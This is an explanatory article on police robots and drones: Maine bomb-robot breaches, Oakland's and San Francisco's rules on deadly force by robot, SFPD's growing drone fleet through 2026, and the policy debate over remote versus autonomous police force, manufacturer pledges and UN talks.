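Police in Maine had used robots to deliver explosives at least twice by the end of 2022. In June 2018, during a standoff in Dixmont, they meant to knock down an outside wall of a house, but the explosion collapsed the roof. Police shot the man inside twice after the blast. He survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit over the explosives. In April 2020, police used a smaller charge to blow a door off a house. The man inside came out firing a gun, and officers shot and killed him.

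The robot's charge killed no one in either case, but both cases are closer than Dallas to the breaching charge that SFPD had described. In Dixmont, police badly misjudged the effect of an explosion on a building. Both breaches were followed by shootings, although two cases are too few to show whether breaching makes a shooting more likely. The tactic received little official scrutiny. As of December 2022, the state attorney general's office had still not finished its review of the 2018 explosion, and its report on the 2020 case covered only the gunfire.

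### Oakland withdraws a similar request

Across the bay, Oakland's police had asked for a similar power weeks earlier. On 21 September 2022, Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz described the department's equipment to a subcommittee of the civilian Police Commission, including a robot-mounted disrupter like the two SFPD owns. Jennifer Tu, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether a live shotgun round would fit in place of the usual blank. According to The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022), he said it would. He said the department had no plan to load one, but then described an active shooter whom officers could not reach.

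Tu asked for an explicit ban. Daza-Quiroz objected, "what if we need it for some situation later on?" The department preferred to allow armed robots in "certain catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". When The Intercept asked for definitions, Daza-Quiroz replied that such incidents "can vary in scope and nature". This exchange is better evidence for the opponents' fear of widening exceptions than most of their historical examples, because the officer wanted to keep the power for situations he could not yet specify.

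After weeks of argument, the Oakland police and the commission agreed in October on a policy that barred offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Daza-Quiroz said the department would keep looking into lethal options. The department then announced that, after talks with the chief, it "no longer wanted to explore that particular option", according to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*. Tu suspected that the police had compromised because a longer dispute would have made them miss AB 481's deadline and risk losing the use of all their robots.

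Oakland's wording was close to Peskin's original sentence. It was stricter than the ban San Francisco eventually passed because it was not limited to deadly force.

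## Rules and use since 2022, and the debate on autonomous force

San Francisco's ban was still in force in late 2026. The policy that the San Francisco Police Department posts online keeps the sentence the Board added in 2022, and two later renewals did not change it. On 29 July 2025, the supervisors voted 11–0 to approve the department's equipment report for 2024 and let it keep using its existing equipment. On 30 June 2026, they did the same for the 2025 report, again by 11–0.

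Neither renewal could have lifted the ban, because both were resolutions and AB 481 requires an ordinance before police use equipment in a new way. The votes are weak evidence of what supervisors think about robots, because each covered the whole equipment inventory. Dorsey and Mandelman, who had opposed the ban, voted for both renewals, and so did Walton, who had spoken at the rally against the robots.

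The ban may become uncertain as the robots wear out. It is part of a policy covering equipment that police acquired before 2022, and by 2026 five of the seven models had passed the ten-year lifespan SFPD expected. The department would need the Board's approval for a new model, and the supervisors would then have to decide whether to repeat the ban.

### What the police report about their robots

Officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects during high-risk operations and searches, according to SFPD's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They used the other robots only in training. The department reported no injuries, complaints or policy violations, and said it still had 17 robots.

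The department compiles these reports itself, and parts of this one appear to be carried over from older documents. It lists the robots' annual cost as $1,445, the same as the estimate in the original policy, although AB 481 requires the full cost, including staff and training. An entry on submachine guns covers 2024 instead of 2025. The report also lists no use of bomb robots outside training all year, which seems odd because the department's own policy describes suspicious packages as a daily matter for police. Either the bomb squad handled its calls without robots or the report omits some calls.

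None of this suggests that a robot secretly hurt someone. A report like this might omit an incident in which a robot frightened or slightly injured a suspect, though a death would be hard to hide.

The same report also covers force used without robots. Officers killed one person with a short-barreled automatic rifle in 2025, and once used explosives to breach a door. They presumably placed that charge by hand, since only the throwable robots went out on operations. SFPD had wanted the option of using a robot for that job.

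Few residents now seem to be paying attention. SFPD (2026) told the Police Commission, its civilian oversight body, that it had received no public feedback at either of its two community meetings on the report.

The first report was due in January 2024, a year after the ordinance took effect. On 7 May, Supervisor Preston wrote to the police chief about the missing report (Preston (2024), *Letter of Inquiry Regarding SFPD Compliance With Assembly Bill 481*). The department put it online on 11 June without telling the Board, according to his office's press release, *New Report Reveals Plans for SFPD Military Gear Spending Spree* (2024).

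During the delay, 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024) suggested that police might bring back "killer robots" and report on them only afterwards. It cited Proposition E, which city voters had passed in March 2024 to give police more freedom to adopt new technology. Proposition E could not legally allow this, because a city measure cannot override AB 481, but the concern had more merit in practice. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told San Francisco Attorney Magazine that "there is no enforcement of AB-481". The Board can refuse to renew its approval, but supervisors who want police to keep their bomb robots will hesitate to do that over a late report.

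A month later, 48 Hills (2024) wrongly reported that the 2022 vote had given police the right to use armed robots that can kill. Its May article had described the rejection correctly.

### The robot dog

SFPD disclosed in its late *2023 Annual Report Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2024) that it intended to "explore the use of" Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Mission Local reported that an operator can steer Spot or send it on autonomous missions. Preston asked when police would buy one. Police replied in *Inquiry regarding Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2023 Annual Report* (2024) that they had made no decision and had only watched a virtual demonstration in March.

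That October, SFPD (2024) told the public that Spot could open doors without damage and cross ground that tracked robots cannot, and called it "a superior tool". By January 2026 the department no longer planned to buy new robots in the coming year unless its current ones broke down. Buying Spot would have tested how far the ban reaches, because it is a new model with some ability to move on its own.

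### Drones: a stricter rule and much wider use

The 2022 policy did not cover drones because SFPD had none. Proposition E authorized police to use drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. On 1 May 2024, the department acquired six before submitting a drone policy to the Board. Jennifer Tu, who had pressed Oakland's police for a ban on armed robots, called this illegal in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* (2024).

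A week before the vote on Proposition E, Asja Steeves, who ran SFPD's policy division, warned colleagues in an email that "Prop. E does not supersede state law". The email reached the San Francisco Standard, and the Washington Examiner's *SFPD in trouble over buying and using drones illegally* brought it to a wider audience. The department denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Robert Rueca, said the email came early in the process and did not represent the department's position, according to Broke-Ass Stuart. His response does not explain the dates, since AB 481 requires approval before police acquire equipment and the department sent its policy to the Board in June.

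The supervisors approved the drone policy 9–2 on 24 September 2024, with Ronen and Walton voting against it, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). Preston voted for it despite his complaints about the purchase.

The drone policy is stricter on force than the rule for ground robots. SFPD's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* forbids fitting drones with "weapons of any kind" and says they "shall not be a force option", so police may not use a drone even to deliver pepper spray. Peskin's original sentence on ground robots was equally broad.

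Meanwhile the fleet grew from six drones to 98, by the inventory in the report for 2025. Several of the models, including the Skydio X10, do not appear in the 2024 policy. Flights rose faster still:

| Period | Drone deployments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 350 | – |
| January–August 2025 | about 1,122 | about 140 |
| January–May 2026 | over 3,500 | over 700 |

The first and last counts come from EFF (Lipton and Hussain (2026), *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*). The middle one comes from the department, which omitted the last four months of 2025 without explanation. The San Francisco Public Press reported that some data in the flight records were vague or missing (Bultman (2026), *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*), so the totals show little about what the drones were doing.

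Some of the 2025 flights were for patrol, a use the 2024 policy does not list. *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, argued that these flights broke state law. When the Board approved the 2025 report, it authorized continued use "as described" in the report, including patrols. The Public Defender replied that the Board cannot approve a new use by resolution or after the fact.

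Guariglia predicted in 2022 that police would use new equipment more and more casually. SFPD's drone record supports his prediction on surveillance but not on force, since no one has accused the department of arming a drone or attacking anyone with one. A written ban on force may be easier to follow than a list of permitted uses, because an officer who arms a drone knows he is breaking the rule, while terms like "critical incident" and "active investigation" are open to interpretation.

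In 2026 the department proposed a new general order on drones. The February draft, SFPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would have allowed them in "any situation in which an SFPD member may be deployed", subject to a short list of prohibitions that included use "as a force option". The draft required sworn officers to operate the drones and treated each drone as "an extension of the member". In the 30 June draft, SFPD kept the ban on force but weakened the operator requirement to say that sworn officers "should" operate the drones.

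The Police Commission delayed the order in September after the Public Defender, the ACLU of Northern California and 13 other groups objected, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash*. On 14 October it voted 5–1 to advance an amended version. That version bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant before officers use a drone to look into a home (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*). The order still needed the Board's approval.

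### Remote control, assistance and autonomy

Both drafts define a drone as an aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously". An earlier instruction, SFPD's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Tactical Company (TAC) (24-02)*, used the phrase "preprogrammed or remotely controlled". These words describe how the aircraft flies and don't authorize software to choose a target. The drafts forbid force under either kind of control.

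The opponents' arguments in 2022 about distance and limited vision concerned remote control, which leaves every decision about force to an officer.

With automated assistance, software does some of the flying, driving or sensing. One drone in the 2024 policy avoids obstacles by itself, and another can hold its position and map a floor plan. An officer would still decide whether to use force. Better sensors could partly address the complaint that a camera shows too little. But if the software also labeled a figure in a dark room as armed, the officer might trust the label and base the decision on a judgment that nobody had checked. Ronen's concern about emotional distance would still apply, and there would be more reason for Walton's concern about malfunctions as software took over more tasks.

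With autonomous target selection, the software would decide whom to attack. If SFPD sent such a machine up the stairs to the barricaded gunman, it would have to distinguish him from a hostage, detect an attempt to surrender and determine whether he was still an imminent threat. No commander could weigh those facts at the moment of the attack. The concern about race would extend beyond whom officers choose to kill to whom the software mistakes for a threat, and one faulty program could repeat the same error in every city that bought it. Supporters of autonomy could reply that a machine feels no fear or anger. That is an advantage over a frightened officer at the door, but a much smaller one over an operator who is already out of danger.

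Hacking is a risk for all these machines. In July 2026, WIRED reported that a sharing link had left live SFPD drone video open to outsiders for about six months, according to the San Francisco Public Defender's Office. The leak also exposed location data, but it did not let outsiders fly the drones. It still makes Walton's question about security harder to dismiss.

### Was the proposal a step towards autonomous killing?

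Preston's office called the machines "killer police robots" and "military robots" in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. The first label is fair if it means robots that police use to kill, but it misleads readers who picture a machine that decides to kill, which is what campaigners against autonomous weapons mean by "killer robots". "Military" is accurate only in the special sense used in AB 481. Scharre correctly noted in 2022 that a human still controlled the robots, which answers the alarm about autonomy but not the objection to remote killing itself.

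Some scholars had written about autonomous force by police robots before San Francisco's votes. After the Dallas killing, the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that some future police robots would be artificially intelligent and able to use force on people, and that lawmakers should prepare rules for them. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator on unlawful killings, argued the same year that fully autonomous weapons should not be used in policing. He thought the case against them was even stronger there than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, and must judge each use of force individually. Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner for a treaty on autonomous weapons, extended its argument to law enforcement in a 2025 report.

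There are practical reasons to see remote killing as a step toward autonomous killing. Once police have a robot that can carry an explosive charge, procedures for using it and officers trained to do so, adding autonomy is partly a matter of new software. Public acceptance of remote killing might also weaken resistance to autonomous killing. But San Francisco's permission of 29 November required one of three named commanders to authorize deadly force. A machine that chose its own target would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless a commander could approve an attack before anyone knew whom it would hit.

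Whether a city's rule on deadly police robots also limits autonomous force depends on how the city writes it. A supervisor could consistently let police kill by remote control but forbid them to use autonomous weapons, since the main objection to autonomy is that no person decides whom to kill. The December 2022 ban forbids deadly force by robot whether a person or a program is in control, so it also bars the ground robots it covers from killing autonomously.

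### Manufacturers, other laws and the UN

In October 2022, weeks before the first vote, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The pledge has little bearing on the robots in the 2022 votes, because Remotec and QinetiQ, which made the heavy ones, did not sign it. It would apply to Boston Dynamics' Spot if San Francisco bought one. The signatories also wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to uphold their laws. A company cannot easily stop police from taping an explosive to a robot they already own, which is roughly what SFPD had in mind.

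Public pressure can sway manufacturers as it swayed the Board. In June 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for a remotely operated drone that could stun an attacker in a school. Most of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. The drone would have had a human operator and a weapon meant not to kill, so the ethics board's objections, like those in San Francisco, did not depend on the machine acting autonomously.

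North Dakota has barred police from arming drones with lethal weapons since 2015, but it does not bar less lethal ones such as Tasers. A 2023 Massachusetts bill, which Boston Dynamics supported, would have banned mounting weapons on robots, with exceptions that included the military. San Francisco's ground-robot rule instead regulates how police use robots. A ban on mounted weapons might not cover a robot that only carries an explosive to a door.

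International talks have concentrated on war. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 they asked an expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's 2026 review conference. But the convention applies to armed conflict and explicitly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, so a new protocol under it would not ordinarily govern a city police force. The UN General Assembly, which is not limited to armed conflict, voted in December 2024 for separate consultations, held in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would cover policing as well as war. If such a treaty regulated only weapons that select their own targets, national and local law would still govern remote-controlled police robots.
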